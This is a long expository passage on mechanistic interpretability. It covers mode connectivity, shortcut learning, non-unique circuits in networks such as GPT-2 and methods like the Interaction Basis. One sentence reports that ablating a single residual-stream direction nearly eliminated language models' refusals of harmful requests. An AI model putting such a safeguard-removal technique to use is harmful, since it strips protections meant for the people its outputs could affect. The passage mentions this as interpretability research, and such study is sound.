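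Earlier matching experiments pose a problem for the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier between two 20-layer ResNets of ordinary width, although both were trained on the same images. If the conjecture is correct, either some other ordering of the units would remove the barrier or the networks differ in some invariance. Because the definition applies to any chosen set of interventions, a defender can always suggest another one to test.

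### Using a barrier to change the mechanism

If small steps leave a network relying on a cue, one remedy is to push it across a barrier deliberately. Lubana and colleagues call their method connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a network θ_C that relies on the cue and adds two terms to the ordinary loss on a small set of images without cues:

- The barrier term is |1 − L|, where L is the loss on images with cues at a random point on the straight line between θ_C and the new network. It is smallest when the loss on this line is 1, well above the loss of a trained network.
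- The invariance term compares the average activations for each category, just before the output layer, on images with and without cues. It is the squared distance between them.

The researchers trained on 47,500 images and kept 2,500 images without cues for fine-tuning. The table shows the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 70% of the original training images had the cue. A network that ignores the cue should have about the same accuracy in the first three columns. In the last column, the cue is intact but the image is random, so such a network should score about 10%, the same as guessing.

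| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium steps | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary, small steps | 74.9% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 91.1% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 70.9% | 95.8% | 29.9% | 65.8% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 69.6% | 87.3% | 18.7% | 72.5% |
| Connectivity-based | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
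| Connectivity-based, no barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| Connectivity-based, no invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

The first four methods kept most of the accuracy on ordinary images, so testing only on ordinary images would not reveal the dependence on the cue. A new network trained on the 2,500 clean images alone reached only 47.5% accuracy, so the connectivity-based method had preserved useful parts of the old network.

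The barrier term alone, without the invariance term, achieved nearly the whole effect on CIFAR-10. On Dominoes, it moved the network across a barrier to a different mechanism, but not the desired one. The network learned to avoid the category that the cue indicated, so its accuracy was 74.6% on images without a cue but 28.2% on images with the correct one.

The comparison slightly favours the new method because it also uses images with cues during fine-tuning, while the other methods use only clean ones. The new method worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the training images had the cue, it still scored 46% on random images, worse than two of the simpler methods.

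### Text classifiers in separate clusters

The cues in these experiments were artificial, and the networks had learned from different data. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found different behaviour among networks trained on identical data. They studied copies of the 2018 language model BERT fine-tuned to classify text. The copies for each task started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the small output layer.

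One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A network can often succeed by checking whether the two sentences use the same words, but this shortcut fails for "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic dataset HANS contains many such pairs. Juneja and colleagues took the five networks that did best on its word-overlap examples and the five that did worst. On the ordinary test data, the loss stayed low along straight lines between networks in the same group but rose along lines between networks in different groups.

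Juneja and colleagues then measured the separation among all the networks. The usual loss barrier compares the loss on a line with the values at its ends, so it can miss a bump in the middle. If the loss starts at 1, falls to 0, rises to 0.8, falls to 0 again and ends at 1, it never exceeds its end values, yet a bump of 0.8 separates the two low points. The team therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any segment of the line.

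Grouping the networks by convexity gap gave two clusters. A network's position relative to the clusters had a correlation of 0.67 with its accuracy on the word-overlap examples, compared with 0.24 for the sharpness of its minimum. The convexity gap is calculated from ordinary test data, so it predicted behaviour on unusual sentences without using any such sentences.

Networks in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster took account of grammar but more often relied on another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete phrase within it. In a second task, recognizing whether two questions have the same meaning, a network's position relative to the clusters correlated at 0.64 with its performance on reordered sentences. In a third, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, networks outside the main cluster were extremely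 rare.

Longer training did not generally merge the clusters. Juneja and colleagues followed the question classifiers from step 15,000 to the end of training at step 34,110. Some networks near the boundary drifted towards the cluster that generalized better, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it.

The order of the units probably does not explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues tried to match the units within each attention head, the best order they found was the existing one, as expected for networks that share pretrained weights. The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary data, so the difference was not confined to unusual sentences. The experiments cover only straight lines, so curved low-loss paths may still join the clusters.

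### Basins and algorithms

These results might suggest that each algorithm has its own basin in the loss landscape, so that knowing a network's basin would be enough to know its algorithm. A network that first memorizes its training examples and later learns a general algorithm would then move from one basin to another.

Research on grokking gives a reason to doubt that networks in the same basin compute in the same way. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer learned modular addition. Circuits for the general algorithm began to form near the start of training, long before the network stopped relying on memorized answers. For much of its training, the network therefore contained both algorithms, with one dominating the output. The visible shape of the loss mostly reflects the dominant algorithm, and a second one can develop within the same basin.

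One can keep the idea that each basin contains only one algorithm by requiring weight settings in the same basin to have the same internal circuits. A network then enters a new basin whenever it gains or loses a circuit, and a network that groks passes through many basins. But this makes the idea true by definition, and one can no longer find the basins by measuring the loss.

The experiments on images and text also don't establish that connected networks compute in the same way. They associate similar behaviour with straight low-loss lines between networks, but Lubana and colleagues found low-loss curves between networks with different mechanisms.

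Lubana and colleagues also claim to prove that such curves always exist in sufficiently large networks. Critics object that the proof rests on a theorem by Simsek and colleagues, which assumes that the smallest network that fits the data is unique apart from the order of its units. This assumption excludes the case in question, where two different mechanisms fit equally well. Lubana and colleagues cite another theorem, by Nguyen, that avoids this problem but appears to need a layer with two hidden units per training example, or 100,000 units for CIFAR-10.

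The objection does not affect the curves found by experiment or the argument from dropout stability described earlier, which does not assume that the two networks work alike. Partway along the path built in that argument, as the outgoing weights shift from one network's units to the other's, the network has two routes from input to output, one through each set of units.

A sceptic may reply that changing how much a network relies on each of two algorithms, A and B, does not turn one into the other, because the network contains both from the start. Reaching B from a network that contains only A requires spare units, in which B can form before it affects the output. A network without spare units may have no low-loss path from A to B, just as an engineer could hardly convert one multiplication circuit into another wire by wire while keeping it working.

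Training may also never follow a low-loss path, even if one exists. If B's outgoing weights are exactly zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero too, so the gradient doesn't move the spare units towards B. Even where the loss is level, random noise in training can keep a network in one part of a valley, because it tends to move the network away from narrow stretches and towards wide ones, where more of the nearby weight settings have low loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) calls the narrow stretches entropic barriers and argues that they divide a connected low-loss region into parts that training rarely leaves.

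To find out when a network settles into one part of a low-loss region, the researchers trained groups of 20-layer ResNets on the same sequence of data up to a chosen point and on different sequences afterwards. If the split came late enough, straight low-loss lines joined the finished networks, and the shared period needed for this was short compared with the whole of training. So a connected low-loss region can contain several mechanisms, even though each training run settles early into the one it ends up with.

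### Looking inside the networks

Networks that behave alike may still use different internal steps, so researchers also need to compare their activations and circuits. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined the activations of image classifiers along straight low-loss lines. They used the two kinds of networks that usually have such lines between them, those that shared the early part of training and those whose units someone has matched afterwards. Let h_A and h_B be the activations of a layer in the two networks on the same image. In nearly every layer, the network at position α had activations

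h ∝ α·h_A + (1 − α)·h_B

The activations at the two ends were clearly different, so the result can't be explained by the two networks already matching. Their mixture also explains why the error stays low. If each network misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the images, both classify at least a fraction 1 − 2ε correctly. For those images, any weighted average of the two networks' outputs also favours the correct category.

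The formula resembles that of the two-route network, applied layer by layer, so it could hold even if the networks at the ends of the line compute the answer in different ways and the middle network merely blends them. The matched ResNets were also 32 times as wide as usual, and very wide networks can have low barriers even if they have learned unrelated units. A gradual change of activations along a line is therefore weak evidence that the networks at its ends compute the answer in the same way.

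Circuit research compares the steps more directly. *Position* (2026), a call for more research on how networks change during training, summarizes several such comparisons. In one from 2024, language models of different sizes and at different stages of training used consistent high-level mechanisms, but the neurons involved varied considerably. Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the attention heads most important for telling apart the senses of a word appeared in different layers in different training runs. In another experiment from 2025, researchers trained hundreds of small models and found that certain attention patterns correlated with certain behaviour on unusual inputs.

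Whether two networks use the same mechanism depends on the level of description. An account such as "some attention head compares the word with its context" may hold for several training runs, while one that names the layer and head may hold for only one. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) applies this to models trained on scientific data, arguing that a circuit from a model of a disease should not count as a definitive account of the disease unless it also appears in models trained from other random starting weights.

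Such comparisons need a reliable way to find circuits, and current methods often disagree about a single network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied two methods that estimate how much each component contributes to a language model's output. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same model and task, the two methods gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

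These figures make comparisons between networks hard to interpret. Two methods applied to the same network can find circuits with an overlap of 0.23, so two networks with that overlap may still work in the same way. Two networks with an overlap of 0.56 may solve a task differently, because a single network can share that many components between different tasks. Comparing networks with one method, and checking how much the circuits it finds for unrelated tasks overlap, would remove part of the ambiguity.

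Running the same method again on the same network and data can also give different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reduces this variation by combining the results from 1,000 randomly thinned versions of the data. Over 40 repetitions on 100 ImageNet categories, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. Without such a check, a researcher might mistake noise in the procedure for a difference between training runs.

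One network may also use several mechanisms for what looks like one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as sentences in the active and the passive voice. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. Across 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap between the two circuits' most important connections was 0.45 when each circuit failed on the other's variant, and about 0.55 for the remaining pairs. Two networks with the same mechanisms could therefore appear to differ if researchers tested them on different mixtures of examples.

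## From undetermined weights to non-unique explanations

Networks that fit the same data can have different weights and take different internal steps. One might conclude that no network has a single correct mechanistic account. The argument has three premises:

1. The data fix the weights only up to a large set of settings.
2. Settings in this set can differ in mechanism.
3. A mechanistic account answers only to the network's behaviour on the data.

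If all three are true, behaviour on the data does not single out one account.

### How well the premises hold

The size of the set depends on the tolerance, but the argument doesn't need a large set. We can't tell from the number of free directions whether the set contains different mechanisms. A network may have a million free directions that only rescale its units and never change the steps of its computation, while in the two-route network a single free direction leads from one mechanism to another.

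The two-route network and the curves of Lubana and colleagues show that low-loss settings can differ in mechanism. The text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues also learned different shortcuts, and they did so from identical data. This matters because a critic may call the first two cases contrived, since someone designed the network and altered the training data for the curves. A mechanistic account should also supply the steps of a computation. A critic may object that any two networks share a mechanism if we describe it coarsely enough, but a description like "It multiplies x and y", which is true of both multiplication routes, leaves out those steps.

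The weakest premise is that an explanation only has to fit the network's behaviour on the data. Researchers who look for circuits also inspect weights, record activations and change parts of the network to see what happens. A defender of the premise can reply that most of these tests still measure outputs, for a sample of inputs and a limited set of changes. That reply supports a weaker premise, and how much the tests leave undetermined depends on which inputs and interventions the researcher tries.

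The conclusion can also mean three different things:

- Nobody can infer a network's mechanism from its behaviour alone.
- A correct account of one trained network may be wrong about a network retrained on the same data.
- A single network with known weights has no unique correct account.

### Inferring a mechanism from behaviour

The fact that training data leave the weights undetermined directly supports the claim that a network's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism. If two settings of the weights give the same outputs on the data but compute them in different steps, an observer cannot tell from those outputs which network produced them. A conflict input can sometimes, but not always, distinguish the two.

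In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks of noisy on-off units that produce the same behavior in different ways. In one network, each of four units receives input from the other three and usually switches on if an odd number of them are on. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, with some errors. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two time steps later, both networks give the same output probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The two networks match only at that delay, but He and colleagues prove that every network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that behaves identically at any chosen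 delay.

Biologists face a similar problem when they fit cell data with sloppy models, whose predictions hardly depend on most parameter combinations. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating is not always understanding* that sloppiness helps these models predict but also makes a good fit poor evidence about the mechanism. Biologists can learn almost nothing from a good fit about those parameter combinations, or about whether the processes they describe take place in the cell.

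Their example is the cell cycle of frog embryos, in which the activity of a protein complex rises and falls about every 40 minutes. A detailed model of the reactions has 13 free parameters. Gelens and colleagues varied two of them, the rates at which the cell makes and breaks down one protein, and adjusted the other 11. About 85% of the pairs they scanned could produce the right period. A smaller model replaces part of the reaction network with a switch-like response curve that biologists have measured directly, which leaves three free parameters. With this model, only about 2% of the pairs gave the right period.

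The smaller model had the benefit of an extra measurement. Gelens and colleagues argue that the detailed model could not use this measurement well, because its response curve depends on all 11 internal parameters and fitting the curve would only select another flat region. They may be right, but the figures of 85% and 2% still come from models constrained by different data.

The analogy with neural networks is limited because a cell model is a hypothesis about a cell, whose true parameters biologists can't look up. A trained network is itself the object to explain, and its weights are stored in a file. The biological argument therefore applies to anyone who infers a network's workings from its outputs, or who treats a network as a theory of whatever produced its training data, but not to someone who examines the network itself. Gelens and colleagues also accept that a sloppy model can be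 understandable if researchers identify the few stiff combinations of parameters that produce its behaviour.

*Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (Freeborn, 2023) argues that the success of sloppy models supports only a minimal belief that they describe real processes. Sloppiness protects a model's predictions against errors in the sloppy parameters, but scientists may still replace the whole model with one that nobody had considered. Freeborn regards changes to parameter values as usually less serious, because the equations stay the same, but he notes that a parameter can in principle switch an entire process on or off. This exception matters much more in neural networks, because the architecture specifies very little about the steps of the computation, so most of the mechanism depends on the weights.

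### Accounts of retrained networks

Whether an account of one network holds for the next depends on which solutions training tends to find. Suppose training runs end with different mechanisms at frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on. Two runs then share a mechanism with probability

p₁² + p₂² + …

If one mechanism appears in 99% of runs and another in 1%, two independent runs have about a 98% chance of sharing a mechanism. That chance falls to 50% if each mechanism appears in half of the runs, although the data could permit both mechanisms equally well in either case. Undetermined weights therefore make an explanation of one trained network unreliable for another only if training does not favour one mechanism.

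An account may also fail to transfer when there are no free directions. If the loss has two isolated minima, each steep in every direction, the network could have a different mechanism at each.

To see how much ordinary training runs vary, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report after each item whether the number of ones so far was odd. They then made interchange interventions. While a network processed one sequence, they replaced the activations of some hidden units with those from another sequence and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time.

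All 30 networks had perfect accuracy, but ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three and one had a circuit size of four. Two networks picked at random from the 30 have the same circuit size only about half the time. Permutation symmetry can't explain the variation, because renumbering the units does not change the circuit size.

He and colleagues also compared five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their random seed. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the 90% threshold, two attention heads were enough in all five models. At 95%, some models needed two heads and others three. One model's circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training.

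Whether the account "two heads carry the answer" still holds after retraining thus depends on the threshold. Some of the variation may also matter less than it seems to, since success rates of 94.9% and 95.1% can give different circuit sizes even if the networks are nearly alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study the general problem of deciding whether two models share an interpretation. They note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation.

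### One network, several accounts

A single trained network can still have a unique explanation even if the training data leave its weights undetermined. A researcher who explains the network already has its weights, and other weights that fit the data belong to other networks. Similarly, two clocks with different gears can show the same time, but anyone who opens one can see its gears.

One fixed computation may still fit several descriptions. A small network for the exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The following weights work:

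h₁ = max(0, x + y)
h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The first hidden unit is positive when at least one input is 1, and the second only when both are, so we can read them as OR and AND. The output is then "OR and not AND". But "exactly one of OR and AND" also gives the right answer for all four inputs. The two accounts differ only when OR is false and AND is true, which never happens for any input.

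An interchange intervention can create the missing case. If we take h₁ from the input (0, 0) and h₂ from (1, 1), the output is −2. If outputs below ½ count as false, this result agrees with "OR and not AND" and contradicts the other account. Some alternatives pass every such test. For example, we can call the first unit's zero state "true", read the unit as NOR (neither input is 1), and reword the last step to match, which gives the same account in different words.

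Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for alternative explanations of a small network trained on XOR. They applied three common criteria:

- Circuit error: how often a part of the network, running alone, gives a different answer from the whole.
- Mapping consistency: whether the logic gates assigned to the units agree with the activations on every input.
- Interchange intervention accuracy: how often the network responds to swapped activations as the proposed algorithm predicts.

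One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with no errors and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations for each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. This is an undercount, because they considered only interpretations in which each gate corresponds to a single unit. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that carry it out, 159 mappings passed the interchange test perfectly. Wider networks had more valid explanations, and networks trained on several functions at once had fewer. They also found multiple valid explanations for a network trained on handwritten digits.

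A false explanation can easily pass a test on XOR, because two binary inputs give only four cases to get right and 16 possible true-or-false functions. Some of the 45,500 explanations may also differ only in wording, as OR and NOR did above. But the explanations were still not unique under the interchange test, which is much stricter than matching outputs.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* investigates when small networks trained on logical functions have several equivalent circuits. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly associated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. As the tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but their circuits became more redundant, so the number of circuits can differ from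 the number of mechanisms.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections between its components. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each always ranked the correct name above the incorrect one when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

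The small overlap makes the circuits look more independent than they are. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, along with most of the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or other parts of the model interfere with what remains of the second circuit.

Chen and colleagues found a core of three connections that gave 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. With all three excluded from the search, Chen and colleagues found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find one for each order in which the two names appear when they split the task that way.

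They conclude that the circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is one of many. More circuits qualify when they don't have to match the model as closely, just as more weight settings qualify under a larger tolerance ε. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

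In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons in three small language models. Answering each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the correct one. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference.

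Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing part of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, some of the multiplicity arises because many small disturbances can overturn a weak preference.

Researchers also disagree on whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that required copying an earlier token, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.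 To check their tests, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly showed that the rules used different components. They suggest that a search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections within the same mechanism. Their tests could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this explains the variation in general. Mahale analysed indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The most common account, at 41%, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next, at 28%, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuits also differed in function,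 disagreeing about 40% of the time on average, so Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

But circuits that disagree this often can't all be faithful to the same model. Many of the 7,561 may therefore be poor explanations rather than equally good alternatives. Mahale shows that a researcher's choice of settings can determine the result, which is a problem for the method whether or not the network has a single mechanism.

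### Whether an account has to be unique

Researchers who still want a unique explanation can ask more precise questions. He and colleagues replace "What is the circuit?" with claims such as "Some set of at most two heads is enough" and "No smaller set is enough". They tested 223 claims of the first kind on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights and confirmed 220, using a test with at most a 5% chance of confirming a false claim. They also confirmed all 118 claims of the second kind, though ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. In each of the five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, exactly one pair of heads was enough at the 90% threshold. A question about a fixed network can therefore have a single answer once someone has chosen the task, the kind of component and the threshold.

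Another way to seek a unique explanation is to define "explanation" more strictly. Causal abstraction requires a map from the network's internal states to those of an algorithm, so that interventions on the two have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that such a map can be too entangled to give much insight into the network. Sun and Toneva add that causal abstraction is all or nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to compare. The forum essay *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* argues that counterfactual tests still leave the connections of a circuit undetermined, and suggests studying the weights instead of the activations.

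Others accept several accounts as equally good. This is easy to defend when the accounts are compatible. The XOR network computes "OR and not AND", and it also counts the ones and subtracts twice the excess over one. Both descriptions are correct, but the arithmetic one is more detailed because it predicts the exact output of −2. "Exactly one of OR and AND" is incorrect because it makes a false prediction about an intervention. Several accounts can all be correct only if they never contradict each other about what the network would do.

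On a more practical view, an explanation is good if it serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation, although understanding it might. For example, when He and colleagues removed one direction from the residual stream in five language models, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Removing this direction changes refusals even if removing other directions would work too.

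Some purposes do require different analysts to agree. Mahale considers the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An audit has little value if two competent analysts, using the same software on the same system, would file contradictory statements about how the system reaches its decisions.

Researchers who judge accounts by interventions also have to specify which interventions. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected group seemed to matter for the answer. But replacing the group's activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried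 information about any particular city.

### Searching for a more interpretable network

The freedom in the weights might also be useful. In 2022, some alignment researchers proposed moving along the set of low-loss settings to reach a network that is easier to understand. For instance, one could look for a low-loss setting in which all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, delete that unit, and repeat until no more units can be removed.

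Counting equations suggests that some low-loss settings may have all of one unit's outgoing weights at zero. If the low-loss set has 500,000 dimensions and each unit has 500 outgoing weights, setting one unit's weights to zero should still leave 499,500 dimensions. But the count does not guarantee that such a setting exists. For example, f = a·b·x fits the target x when ab = 1. Adding the condition a = 0 gives two equations for two weights, which should leave isolated points, but no setting satisfies both.

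Critics of the proposal also questioned its assumption that the low-loss set is connected, because real-world tasks may be too complex for any network to be large enough to guarantee this. But the search needs only a low-loss path from the trained network to a simpler one.

But a network with fewer units is not necessarily easier to understand, because each remaining unit may respond to several unrelated things. Critics suggested looking instead for sparse connections or for units that correspond to human concepts.

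Even if the search succeeds, the simpler network may no longer work like the original. If every training input to the seven-weight network lies between 0 and 2, we can delete its second unit without changing the output for any of them, and describe the result as max(0, x). This formula describes the new network correctly, but for an input of 3 it gives 3, while the original network gives 2. A developer could avoid the mismatch by using the simpler network in place of the original, but would then have to retest it on inputs outside the training data.

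## Accounts that ignore the free directions

An account of a network can avoid depending on undetermined weights by using only properties that stay the same when the weights move along free directions. To test any account for this invariance, a researcher can move the weights while keeping the outputs on the data within the tolerance ε, then work out the account again for the new weights. If the account changes, it contains something that the data do not fix.

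In the two-pixel function with x₂ = x₁, the statement "the first pixel has a weight of 1" fails the test because it is true of (1, 1) but false of (11, −9). The statement "the weights add up to 2" passes because it is true of both.

An account can fail the test and still be correct. When a = 1 in the two-route network, the output comes from route A, even though a could move to 0 without changing any output on the data. Failing the test only means that nobody could have established the account from those outputs alone.

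Requiring an account to stay the same along every free direction would rule out all mechanistic accounts. Suppose that moving along free directions can reach every weight setting that gives the same outputs on the data. An account that stays the same across all these settings can depend only on the outputs, so it describes only the network's behaviour. A useful method has to require less, for example by removing only certain kinds of freedom.

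Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a representation invariant in this way will be easier to interpret, because weights with no effect hide the structure of the computation. They also conjecture that a fully invariant representation would need only as many numbers as the effective parameter count. As partial support, they show how to rewrite a ReLU network so that each free direction of certain kinds leaves at least one pair of variables in neighbouring layers unconnected. In the two-pixel function, the second pixel repeats the first, so one can add its weight to the first pixel's. Both (1, 1) and (11, −9) then become (2, 0), and the second pixel has no connection to the output. But fewer connections do not guarantee that a network is easier to interpret, so the first conjecture needs testing on trained networks.

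### The Interaction Basis

The Interaction Basis is their practical proposal. It replaces the units of each layer with new coordinates for the layer's activations, in two steps:

1. Find the principal directions of the activations over the data. Drop those along which the activations hardly vary, and rescale the rest so that the activations vary equally along each.
2. In these coordinates, compute the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the activations. Use the principal directions of the gradients as the final coordinates, and drop those to which the outputs hardly respond.

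These steps remove the freedom that comes from low-dimensional activations and gradients, but not the freedom that comes from ReLU units switching on together. Rewriting the layer by replacing the activations h with Rh and the next weight matrix W with WR⁻¹, for an invertible matrix R, leaves the resulting coordinates the same up to their signs, unless two directions tie in importance. In a network without activation functions, a closely related version of the method makes each coordinate affect just one coordinate of the next layer.

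The derivation assumes that activations and gradients vary independently and that each eigenvector of the Hessian belongs mostly to one layer. The second assumption looks doubtful for language models, because Granziol and Juarev found strong interactions between the layers of these models.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a less computationally demanding version that uses gradients with respect to the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with ordinary principal components, which ignore gradients. To measure how sparsely the coordinates interact, they removed as many connections between neighbouring layers as they could without noticeably reducing performance.

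The clearest success was a small CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 60 units. About 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, and the new coordinates always needed fewer connections than principal components. In each layer, a single direction separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the direction to its average value for the correct group (animals or vehicles) raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports this interpretation.

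In five one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components and three in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. Its directions were no more likely than the principal components to correspond to a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm that such transformers learn.

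The method did not achieve its aim in language models. In GPT-2 small, which has 85 million weights apart from its embeddings, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, whether they used the new basis or principal components. The new basis was slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, as the first four principal components did, and most of the others had no clear meaning. In TinyStories-1M, a model with one million weights, the new basis gave consistently sparser connections than principal components, but the researchers did not consider even this improvement large enough for their purposes.

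They suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A network can do this by giving features overlapping directions, called superposition, which works if few features are active at once. No set of perpendicular axes can then give each feature its own coordinate. The method may also have had little to remove, because Wang and colleagues measured that the residual stream of a language model fills about 90% of its dimensions.

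### Following a free direction to its limit

The manifold boundary approximation method, which Transtrum and colleagues describe for sloppy models in physics and biology, turns free directions into a simpler formula. It repeats four operations:

1. Find the flattest direction, the eigenvector of the Fisher matrix with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Starting in that direction, follow the straightest path on the model manifold until it reaches an edge. There, some parameters typically go to zero or infinity, or become equal.
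3. Write down the formula that holds in this limit, which has one parameter fewer.
4. Refit the remaining parameters to the original model's predictions.

Suppose two substances decay at rates 1 and 1.2, and the measurements give e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t) at times 1, 2 and 3. The predictions depend strongly on the average of the rates and only weakly on their difference. The set of possible predictions has an edge where the rates are equal, because moving the rates past each other only repeats earlier predictions with the rates swapped. At this edge the formula becomes 2e^(−θt), and refitting it gives θ ≈ 1.093, which keeps all three predictions within 0.002 of the originals. The shorter formula also describes the system, as two substances that decay at about the same rate.

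The same idea works for a single unit of a neural network. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit 10·tanh(0.1x) almost equals x. Increasing the outgoing weight and shrinking the incoming one, while keeping their product at 1, changes the output by at most 0.0033, no matter how large the outgoing weight becomes. In the limit, the unit computes exactly x, so a single slope can replace the two weights, which makes it clear that the unit is acting linearly. In the opposite limit, where the incoming weight is very large, a tanh unit becomes a switch between two values.

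Scaling this up to a whole network is difficult. Each round removes one parameter, so removing 90% of the weights from a million-weight network would take 900,000 rounds. Each round also starts by finding the flattest direction, which corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue, and the usual methods for large matrices are least accurate for the smallest eigenvalues.

### Directions that matter for some inputs

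Neither method distinguishes a direction that matters slightly for every input from one that matters greatly for a few. Suppose the dataset for the two-pixel function consists of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they fix both weights, so no direction is free on the whole dataset. But w₂ has no effect on the output for (1, 0), and w₁ has none for (0, 1). The directions left free by each input therefore show which weights the network uses for which inputs.

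*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) bases a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition on this. It describes a hypothetical network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Many units in several layers may contribute, but the fact could still correspond to one vector in weight space. Changing the weights along this vector would change the output on inputs that call for the fact, but removing the vector from the weights would have no effect on any other input.

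The method writes the weights as a sum of components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, where each component is as long a list as θ itself. Training adjusts the components to meet three requirements:

- They must add up to the original weights.
- Few of them should be needed for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to an output, keeps only the top contributors, and trains these to reproduce the original output.
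- Each should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested this method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, including one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has units. The method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, which seriously limits the method.

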